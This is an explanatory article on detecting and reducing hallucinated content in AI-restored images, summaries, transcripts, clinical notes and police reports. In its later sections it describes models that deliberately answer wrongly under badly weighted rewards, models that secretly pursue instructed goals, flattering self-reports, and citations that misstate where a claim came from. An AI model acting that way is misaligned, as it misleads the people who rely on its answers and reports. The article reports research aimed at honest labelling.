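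An example with one pixel shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the source leaves the pixel's true value uncertain, following a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. Software that always answers 100 has an error variance of 100. Realistic software draws its answer from the same bell curve without knowing the true value, so the variance of the answer adds to the variance of the true value, and the error variance is 200. The factor is exactly two for bell-curve data and two or more for other data. The black-and-light block has the same ratio, with an average squared error of 10,000 for flat grey and 20,000 for a random choice among the six possible arrangements.

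The exact shape of the theorem's rise from 1 to 2 depends on measuring realism with the Rényi divergence, though Cohen and colleagues expect similar curves for other measures. The theorem also describes the best possible system, so a mediocre one can still become both more realistic and more certain. Entropy power doesn't distinguish between unpredictable detail in grass and in a number plate.

The trade-off shows up in practice. When Cohen and colleagues compared algorithms for filling in missing parts of images, hallucination and distortion increased with realism. FixAnything shows a small effect in the same direction. Increasing the denoising steps from 5 to 50 made its output look more like the real footage by a standard measure of perceived similarity, but lowered its PSNR from 18.02 to 17.65 dB.

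Norouzi Kandalan and colleagues chose accuracy over realism for their solar images. They left out adversarial training, which rewards a network for producing images that another network can't tell from real ones, because any invented texture would amount to fabricated measurements. A photo app can offer both by showing a sharp version alongside the average of several runs, which is blurry only where the runs disagree.

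### New artifacts in faster brain scans

Hospitals already use software that reconstructs MRI scans from fewer measurements. Iagaru and colleagues quote a study in which Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain scans with faster ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product. Image quality was rated good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, and 95.7 percent of the sequences (series of images taken with particular scanner settings) were rated at least as good as the standard ones.

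New artifacts appeared in 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences, commonly in the brainstem and the deep grey matter, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3 percent. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined. In two patients, new artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for signs of disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, showed no lesions there.

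The 84.8 percent counts new artifacts of any kind, not just false lesions, but it shows how little an overall rating reveals about individual regions. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients on a five-point scale, without knowing which scans the software had accelerated. Such ratings are a reasonable way to decide whether a scanner setting is good enough for routine use. The purpose of a map is to show a radiologist which bright spot to check with another sequence, which these ratings can't do.

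### Which method to use

A developer can combine these methods by using the spread between runs as a rough prediction of error, scaling it with calibration images, and then testing by hand the few details that would change someone's decision. All of the methods need more than the finished picture, so the tool that restores an image should make the map while it still has the source and the model.

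| What is available | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model with random output | Repeated sampling | Shows no spread where the model is consistently wrong |
| A model and true images similar to the new ones | Conformal intervals or a confidence mask | Correct only on average, so it can fail for a region or a group |
| Several models to compare, and true images | CHEM | Can't check a new image whose true version is unknown |
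| The degradation formula and a large collection of sharp images | Search for the two most different scenes that fit | Misses alternatives that aren't in the collection |
| A linear degradation formula and one detail in question | Pasting the detail in or out by hand | Tests only the details someone thinks of |
| One image of a smooth scene, with some pixels missing | Smoothness bounds | Wrong if the gap hides a sharp feature |
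| Only the finished picture | None of these | The source or the model is needed |

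## Finding the unsupported statements in a summary

A summary is easier to check than a restored photograph because its source usually still exists in full. Anyone who has both texts can compare them, even without access to the model that wrote the summary. Checking one claim at a time works best, since a single sentence can mix observed and inferred content.

### Checking one claim at a time

The procedure has four steps:

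1. Split the summary into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. Find the passage or passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages establish the claim.
4. Label the claim as stated in the source, concluded from it, added from outside, or contradicted.

Suppose that software transcribes a short meeting at a museum. Dana says that the Leeds exhibition was due to open on 3 May and will now open on 17 May. Luis reports that six display cases arrived on Monday and that "two of the six are cracked". Mei asks who will call the supplier, and a voice that the software can't identify answers, "I can do that." Dana then proposes keeping tickets at £8 for now, and Luis agrees, adding that they will look at the price again in June. The software produces this summary:

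> The exhibition in Leeds, West Yorkshire, will open on 17 May, two weeks later than planned. Cracked display cases caused the delay. Four of the six cases are intact. Luis will call the supplier. The £8 ticket price is final.

The five sentences contain eight claims.

| Claim | What the transcript offers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The exhibition will open on 17 May | Dana gives the date | Stated |
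| That is two weeks later than planned | Dana gives both dates | Concluded |
| Leeds is in West Yorkshire | Nothing | Added (and true) |
| Cracked cases caused the delay | A delay and cracked cases, but no link between them | Added |
| Four of the six cases are intact | Luis says two are cracked | Concluded, on an ordinary reading |
| Someone will call the supplier | Mei's question and the reply | Concluded |
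| That person is Luis | An unidentified voice | Added |
| The £8 price is final | "For now", with a review in June | Contradicted |

Only two of the three additions need a mark. Nobody will act differently because the summary adds that Leeds is in West Yorkshire, but the museum might blame its supplier for the delay, and the call may never happen if Luis wasn't the one who offered. The claim about the ticket price should be corrected rather than marked.

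Carelessly splitting a summary into separate claims can hide an unsupported statement. If the software divides "cracked display cases caused the delay" into "there was a delay" and "some display cases are cracked", both pieces pass and the invented cause is never checked. The annotation rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore require the pieces to preserve causal, temporal and conditional links. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also keeps negations, quantities and words such as "might". It hides the source from the model that splits the summary, so the source can't influence the wording of the claims.

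Language models split text into claims well when told to. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 made no sense on their own, and the model had left out three others. Those answers were tidy factual prose, and a summary full of "it" and "that" may be harder to split.

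Some claims are supported only by several passages taken together. If Dana had mentioned the two dates ten pages apart, a checker given one page at a time would find no support for "two weeks later". The retromorphic method first searches overlapping chunks of the source for evidence, then checks every claim again against the whole source.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the labels. Let D be the source document, E knowledge of the outside world, and s a sentence in the summary. ⊨ means "logically implies", and ⊭ means "does not logically imply".

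- Stated or concluded: D ⊨ s. The sentence counts as stated if everything in it has an equivalent in the source, and otherwise as concluded.
- True addition: D ⊭ s, but D and E together imply s.
- Fabrication: D doesn't contradict s, but even D and E together don't imply it.
- Contradiction: D ⊨ not-s.

True additions and fabrications both count here as added from outside.

Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by various models. About 61 percent were stated in the source, 13 percent were concluded from it, 9 percent were true additions and 12 percent were fabrications. About 6 percent of the sentences by GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, were fabrications or contradictions, while 16 percent were true additions or ambiguous. Newer models may differ, but if a good model's additions are mostly true, a fact-checker that looks only for falsehoods will miss most of the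 statements the source doesn't support.

### Entailment models and language models as judges

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label is "neither" if the passage is Luis's remark about the cracked cases and the claim is that those cases caused the delay. A general language model can do the same job if the prompt defines the labels, and researchers then call it a judge.

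Ding and colleagues tested both kinds of checker, along with ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal activity.

| Checker | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flags that were right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 72.0% | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 71.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| MiniCheck 7B, an entailment model | 25.7% | 55.4% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 21.3% | 90.1% | 60.4% |
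| ReDeEP | 66.7% | 20.1% | 57.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's success rates on faithful and unfaithful sentences, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best judge missed more than a quarter of the fabrications and contradictions, even though it used web pages the human annotators had already collected.

These scores leave out the true additions, which the judges mostly labelled as faithful. In one example, the source says the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A reader needs to know golf to connect the two. Ding and colleagues suspect that the judges fill this gap from memory without detecting it. If so, a judge can make the same addition as the summarizer and therefore fail to flag it.

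Cheaper checkers have been catching up with more expensive ones on LLM-AggreFact, an older benchmark that scores checkers by their average balanced accuracy across eleven sets of human-labelled claims. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a test on 495 of the benchmark's claims in which a small model that outputs probabilities instead of text was statistically tied with a frontier model. The two models made different errors, so a developer could run both and send the claims they disagree on to a person.

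Small error rates add up over a whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared five open models with a human annotator on 492 sentences. The most accurate model disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate on up to 29 percent. If a judge wrongly flags one supported claim in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a summary with ten supported claims has a 65 percent chance of at least one false flag.

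### Citations that don't support their sentence

A summarizer can also generate a citation with each sentence, so the reader doesn't have to search for the source passage. But the cited passage may be on the same topic without supporting the sentence. In the museum summary, the sentence about the cause of the delay could cite Luis's remark about the cracked cases. A reader who follows the link will see that Luis did make the remark, but may not notice that he didn't mention the opening date in it.

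The software still has to check whether the cited passage establishes the claim. It should also be able to cite several passages for one claim, because "two weeks later" can only be checked against both dates. It should be able to cite no passage too, because if every sentence must have a citation, the software will attach an irrelevant one to a statement that didn't come from the source.

The same idea applies to body-camera footage, with timestamps as the citations. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) had AI systems turn 27 published British police recordings, 118 minutes in all, into lists of events. Each event had a start and end time, so a reviewer could go straight to the footage. Even for the system that did best on most measures, the recordings didn't support 13.6 percent of the events.

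### Detectors that flag words as the model writes them

As a language model writes, each word or part of a word has a corresponding list of numbers inside the network, h. A linear probe turns this list into a warning score:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If p exceeds a chosen threshold, the software highlights the word. The calculation takes so little computation that it can run while the text is being written.

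In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented entities, such as people or products, in long answers. The probes did far better than methods based on the model's uncertainty. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on entities.

Such a probe has little to detect in the museum summary, because West Yorkshire exists and Luis was at the meeting. But West Yorkshire doesn't appear in the transcript, and nothing there connects Luis with the phone call.

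Other detectors look for signs that the model failed to use the source. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites research that attributes departures from a source to the model attending to its own earlier words instead. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks the model's internal activity into simpler features and uses them to predict whether an answer is consistent with the supplied passages.

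In the table, four out of five of ReDeEP's flags were false alarms, but the test may be unfair to it. Some of the summaries came from closed models such as GPT-5, whose internal activity outsiders can't see, so ReDeEP had to use the internal activity of a different model as it processed those summaries. Developers who run a detector inside their own summarizer don't have this problem.

### How much inference is ordinary reading

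The transcript doesn't strictly imply that four display cases are intact, since Luis might have inspected only two. But most listeners would assume that someone who says "two of the six are cracked" would have mentioned damage to the others. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of how people use language as part of the document, which would make the claim that four are intact a conclusion rather than an addition. By contrast, the location of Leeds and the meaning of a green jacket in golf are knowledge of the world.

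This line is harder to apply in medicine, where readers share a lot of specialist knowledge. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by a company's research team, tested two sets of instructions for a judge on notes from 100 medical consultations. The average hallucination rate was 35.2 percent when the judge accepted only what someone had explicitly said. It fell to 9.1 percent when the judge also accepted reasonable medical inferences, close to the human reviewers' 10.4 percent. The team concludes that the stricter instructions mostly penalize good clinical reasoning.

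It is fair to criticize a rule for flagging "metformin" when the patient used the brand name Glucophage. But the lenient rule also accepts "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, and a doctor who reads that phrase later will assume that somebody looked at the patient. Similar averages also don't show that the judge and the reviewers flagged the same claims.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave one model 1,295 possible errors in AI-written medical notes. The model upheld 9.3 percent when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject, and 79.0 percent when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. An error rate therefore means little without the instructions used to produce it.

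Asking people doesn't always settle whether a statement is unsupported, because they can disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Human reviewers can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to inference. Benchmarks often ask them for one verdict on a whole summary, which should fail if any sentence is unsupported. Zhang and colleagues found signs that reviewers pass a summary when most of it is right. In one benchmark, all five of their model judges flagged at least one sentence in 40 percent of the summaries that people had passed. In the other three benchmarks, the figure was between 2 and 14 percent. An annotator rechecked 78 flagged sentences from the four benchmarks and found that 61 were unfaithful.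 A checker may therefore score well by agreeing with reviewers simply because it is as lenient as they are.

Since reviewers disagree about where ordinary reading ends, it seems best for software to record that a claim depends on outside knowledge, then consider the reader when deciding whether to show a mark. A doctor doesn't need a mark on "metformin", though a patient might. A diagnosis that nobody named in the consultation should be marked for both, because it could change the treatment and both would assume the clinician had made it.

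### Invented speech in transcripts

All these checks compare a summary with a transcript. If speech recognition software has invented a sentence, the transcript will contain it, and a summary that repeats it will pass.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these, 38 percent, or about 50, were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people or things. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that invented text was more common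 in recordings with long pauses.

Later studies have concentrated on audio without speech, where the correct transcript is empty. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3 percent of such inputs, often stock phrases from subtitles. Their *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the most common inventions so that software can filter them out, but such a filter can't catch an invention that fits the conversation.

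Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9 percent for the same version on a different set of sounds. They cut this to 27.3 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity, which made its transcripts of real speech only slightly worse. Other recognizers have the same problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognizers wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise, while the paper's own system did so for 4.5 percent.

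These rates come from tests designed to provoke the error, so they don't predict how often it happens in an ordinary meeting. They do show that the places to check are stretches where nobody seems to be speaking. If someone has kept the recording, software can compare it with the transcript and flag any words that fall in those stretches.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the clinician to sign. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and different models then tried to refute each important error in two further passes. At least one of these errors survived in 31.3 percent of the notes.

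The software made many of the errors by filling gaps. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note described a physical examination of the rash. Where a patient's name was inaudible, a scribe supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That patient had chest pain, so the error could have led a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed.

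The scribes had no patient records, which in real use would often supply a name. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8 percent. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 errors. But they also upheld all 13 rejected errors mixed into the samples, so they may have tended to accept whatever they were shown.

Evidence from real clinics suggests a lower rate of invented content. In a 2024 trial at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report invented content in 11.5 percent of the rated notes, omissions in 18 percent and errors with a risk of serious harm in 5.3 percent. The doctors were volunteers who relied on their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, so they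 may have missed plausible additions. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, 143 had no edits. Some of those may have been correct, but the data can't show whether anyone read them closely.

A low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found inventions in 1.47 percent of them. Of those inventions, 44 percent could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If each sentence had the same independent chance of containing an invention, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26 percent chance of containing at least one.

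Doctors also write things that reviewers can't find in the recording. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* compared AI notes with notes that doctors wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. According to Fox and colleagues, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the doctors' notes. The scribe's vendor ran the study, and the reviewers answered only a yes-or-no question. A fair test of a scribe still needs such a comparison, because some of what counts as an AI error may be normal practice in note-writing.

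An obvious precaution is to tell the model not to fill gaps. Under the prompt in *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a model must not infer, guess or add normal examination findings, and must write "No information provided" in any section that the conversation doesn't support. That note is more useful to the next doctor than an invented examination, because it shows that the patient may still need a real one.

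### Police reports

Draft One, software from the body-camera maker Axon, drafts police reports from the audio of an officer's camera. The audio can't show what a suspect was wearing or which way someone ran, so the drafts contain bracketed placeholders that prompt the officer to add such details. A placeholder makes a gap visible, but only where the software detects that something is missing.

In Heber City, Utah, a draft police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant told a local television station that the software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The department was testing Draft One and a rival product, Code Four, and kept using AI but with more review, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026).

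The frog was easy to spot, but the cause of the mistake is harder to guard against. The software failed to separate the film's dialogue from the speech of people at the scene. Because that dialogue was in the audio, a checker that only matched words might have found support for the report. If a crime drama had been on the television, the same failure could have added a believable threat.

A checker for police reports has to establish who said something as well as whether anyone said it, because a misattribution could make an officer's suggestion look like a suspect's admission. In Mustafa and Husain's test, the system that did best on most measures attributed 27.7 percent of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer. That rate may not hold for routine encounters, since no police force has used the system and the test recordings were mostly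 high-profile footage published by news outlets.

Axon says Draft One halves the time needed to write a report (Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026)). Mustafa and Husain cite a randomized trial that found no change in completion time with a tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided against keeping Draft One after a three-month trial (Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025)). Officers who are expected to save time have a reason to skim the draft, and checking it carefully may use up whatever time the software saves.

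Mustafa and Husain also point out that studies of the audio tools have measured adoption and time saved, but not whether the reported events appear in the recording. A police department could check this by taking a random sample of the software's drafts, before officers edit them, and having someone who wasn't at the scene compare each claim with the audio and video.

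## Training a system to say what it inferred

Checking a finished summary takes a second system, and even good checkers miss many unsupported statements. A developer could instead train the summarizer to mark its own additions as it writes, although ordinary training discourages this.

### Why training rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. On such an exam, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". In the museum transcript, an unidentified voice offers to call the supplier. If the model gives Luis a 40 percent chance of being the speaker, writing "Luis" earns 0.4 points on average, and writing "speaker unclear" earns none.

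The team examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth used a rubric that could score that response below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers compete on these scores, so a model that always guesses will outrank one with the same knowledge that abstains when uncertain. Nature has since published the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

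Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their grading. Each question would include a threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would still score zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9. Even at 0.5, "Luis" would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should leave the name out.

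This discourages wrong guesses but not true additions. The remark that Leeds is in West Yorkshire would still get full marks, and the model would gain nothing by disclosing that the remark came from outside the transcript.

Many developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Something similar probably happens with images. Raters scored PULSE's invented faces almost as high as real photographs, so a developer who trained on such ratings would have little reason to leave a face blurred.

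### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy is to make the model state a confidence and to score that number as well as the answer. The usual score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose a claim is right with probability 0.7:

- Stating 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
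- Stating 1.0 gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.
- Stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

If the true probability is p and the model states a confidence of c, the expected error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The model can't change the second term, and the first term is zero only when c equals p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with the usual point for a right answer. The model reasons, answers, assesses its own uncertainty and states a number q. A program then checks the answer and pays

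R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the better-paid attempts more likely. The team proves that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right, together with its true probability.

The training data suits the problem of models filling gaps with inference, because it often lacks the text needed to answer a question. Each of the 20,000 questions originally came with two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. The team removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions.

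The trained model got 62.1 percent of the test questions right, compared with 63.0 percent for a model rewarded only for correctness. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46. The confidence scores were less useful for identifying individual errors. A right answer got a higher score than a wrong one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

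If the reward puts too much weight on the squared error relative to correctness, the model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of doubling that weight. When the model has a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is worse than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. With the original weight, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09, so trying is worthwhile.

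With the doubled weight, a small model's accuracy fell from 21 to 10 percent on the hardest questions in one set and from 63 to 53 percent on the easiest. On a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Some models trained with badly balanced rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

"Unknown" is a failure if the model could have worked out the answer, but it is the right response when the transcript doesn't identify the speaker. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. Saying so seems better for a summary, because people can copy a guessed name without its confidence score.

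A summary also needs a number for each claim. *LoVeC* (2025) scores the confidence attached to each statement, with a penalty that rises steeply for confident errors. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that a single reward for accuracy and confidence together led their model to give uniformly high confidence to everything. They separated the two:

1. They fine-tuned the model to break its answer into claims, each with a confidence, then rewarded it for claims that were relevant and checkable.
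2. They corrected the confidence figures in its outputs, left the claims unchanged, and trained it to prefer the corrected versions.
3. They rewarded accurate claims, while shielding the confidence figures from this last reward.

In the third stage, a correct claim adds 0.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be correct. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 46 to 66 percent, but the model did not become better calibrated on them, since the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 0.12 to 0.19.

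Newer methods try to improve the confidence values. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidence values it already produces. For example, a model that always outputs 0.9 is never rewarded for outputting 0.4.

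### Why the source needs its own label

A calibrated model might be more confident in a claim it inferred than in one it was told. It might give the inference "Leeds is in West Yorkshire" a confidence of 0.99, and the stated claim "The exhibition will open on 17 May" only 0.9, because the date has already moved once.

So the model needs a second number, s, for the probability that the source establishes the claim. The same scoring rule can train it:

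penalty = (c − z)² + (s − u)²

Here c is the stated confidence that the claim is true, z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't, and u is 1 if the source establishes the claim and 0 if it doesn't. If the model states 0.99 for both numbers on the West Yorkshire claim, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.98, so a reward with only the first term would barely penalize the model.

Finding u for thousands of training examples is difficult. Automatic judges mostly label true additions as faithful, so a summarizer trained on those labels would learn to leave the additions unmarked. The developer needs labels that don't come from these judges.

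### Fine-tuning on labelled sources

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to follow each sentence of an answer with the source sentences behind it and a label for how it used them. The label "quotation" covers copying and close paraphrase, "compression" covers condensed material, and "inference" covers conclusions that the source logically supports. The work had three steps:

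1. GPT-4o proposed labels for existing long answers. Annotators screened the proposals, and three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence.
2. The team fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 12,540 of these examples.
3. On another 5,256 examples, it rewarded the model for text close to the reference answer and for labels that matched the experts' labels. A label counted only if the document, the sentence and the relation were all correct.

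Fine-tuning raised the model's score for its labels from 33 to 50 out of 100, on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing labels. Training with rewards then raised it to 51. The best of 14 other models, which were given only instructions, scored 45. Labels for inference and compression were much harder to get right than labels for quotation.

All three labels describe observed content, because even "inference" requires support from the source. The team left out an earlier scheme's "other" category, which they considered rare and ambiguous, and the experts revised or discarded sentences without full support. The training data therefore contained no sentences correctly labelled as outside additions. Given the museum transcript, the model would probably attach the West Yorkshire remark to whichever sentence mentions Leeds.

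*CiteEval* (2025), a scheme for evaluating citations, uses the label "Model" for sentences that rest only on the model's own knowledge. A training set could use the same label.

Developers can also make the labels without annotators. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) builds pairs of examples in which a model can use either a supplied text or its own stored knowledge, but not both, so the origin of each answer is known in advance. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) change a fact, such as a date, everywhere it appears in the documents and ask the question again. The model took the date from the documents if it answers with the new one, and from memory if it answers with the old one.

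Where a model got a claim is a slightly different question from whether the document supports it. If a model produces a date from its training data and the document gives the same date, the date counts as observed and the reader needs no mark. The origin still matters to the developer, because a model that relies on its training data will be wrong when the document reports a change, such as a postponed opening.

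### A separate report after the answer

Asking a model to mark its inferences inside a summary creates a conflict if the marks make the summary look worse. A developer can reduce this conflict by having the model finish the summary first, then report what it inferred, and by rewarding that report separately. OpenAI took this approach in its December 2025 work on "confessions". *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how the company trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded honesty separately from the task. The confessions had a low rate of missed misbehaviour.

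If the summary and the report earn separate rewards, the model loses no points on the summary by admitting in the report that nobody linked the cracked cases to the delay. But the invented cause is still in the summary, and someone who receives only the summary won't see the admission. The software has to use the report to mark the sentence as inferred or remove it.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to give such reports using only 770 short examples. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In every example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. In later tests, the model had instructions to secretly pursue a second goal. When questioned afterwards, it almost always admitted having the goal, while the original model always denied it.

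The habit of admitting simple factual mistakes carried over to a very different situation, in which the model had secret goals, but the model still pursued those goals as often as before. The training also deliberately included wrong answers, which lowers accuracy on questions of that kind. The model reported what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded, but a report on a summary has to describe what the model actually wrote.

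*Split Personality Training* confines the training for honest reporting to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model answers, so this training can't make the answers worse. Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so in theory it could make them worse.

These methods all assume that the model has something accurate to report. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested this with one-sentence documents and simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Replacing the document after the answer but before the question about its source never changed the report, although the model could quote the new document. When the team instead kept the words of the dialogue the same but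 copied in the internal state from a run with a different document, the report switched every time.

The model's report therefore depends on a trace left by answering, and training might make that trace clearer. But the trace may show only that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues also did not establish how accurate such reports are in general, and a long summary is much harder to account for than a single fact.

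For a developer, asking a model about a particular sentence it has just written is more useful than asking how often it adds things. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and found the predictions no better than the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general". The models' answers about themselves were also more flattering.

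### Leaving a gap or asking

Sometimes the model should not fill the gap. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains a model to answer from the supplied documents when it is confident and otherwise to say "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for correctly naming the missing information. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions and remained strong on answerable ones.

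*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a model most for asking for the missing fact, less for giving a conditional answer, and less still for abstaining, and it penalizes unsupported assumptions. With the museum transcript, the model could ask who offered to make the call, write "if the speaker was Luis, he will call the supplier", or write "speaker unclear". The ranking suits an assistant talking with someone who attended the meeting. Software that processes recordings overnight has nobody to ask, so it should leave a gap and note what is missing.

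Another approach removes training examples that teach a model to make statements it has no basis for. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) deletes claims outside the model's knowledge from the answers used to fine-tune it. The method can delete too much. In one example, it reduced a description of ChatGPT to its developer and underlying model, removing facts that the model being fine-tuned had already learned, such as ChatGPT's ability to translate.

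### How trained marks fail

A model can avoid blame by hedging every claim. Suppose half the claims in a summary are 95 percent likely to be right and the other half 45 percent. A model that writes "70 percent" beside each one is calibrated on average, but its numbers don't help a reader decide what to check. The Brier score penalizes this, with an expected error of 0.21 for the uniform 70 percent and about 0.15 for the accurate probabilities. A reward for source labels must likewise penalize false marks, or the model can catch every addition by marking every sentence as inferred.

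A model rewarded only for avoiding errors can score well by writing very little. Some rewards for factual accuracy therefore add points for detail and relevance, including one that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses for comparison.

Models can also learn the format of marks without learning to apply them accurately. In the test by Wei and colleagues, GPT-5 followed the required label format 99.85 percent of the time but scored only 18 out of 100 for the labels themselves. The trained model followed the format equally often and scored 51. Some of the labels that differed from the experts' choices may be reasonable alternatives, but correct formatting is no evidence that the labels are right.

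If raters prefer an unmarked summary six times out of ten, training on their choices will tend to remove the marks. No published experiment seems to test this directly. When Wei and colleagues dropped the reward for labels and kept only the reward for text, the label score fell to 25, but the answers also got much worse. The text reward is averaged over the sentences a model writes, so the model may have learned to write fewer. A sensible precaution is to hide the marks from raters and score the marks separately.

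A mark that misstates how the model produced the output is the hardest failure to spot. When Abbas and colleagues changed facts in the documents, six small open models still gave the old value for 1 to 16 percent of the claims tested. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of these answers, about as often as when they had used the documents. The cited passages contained a different value, yet a standard entailment model could not distinguish these answers from the others.

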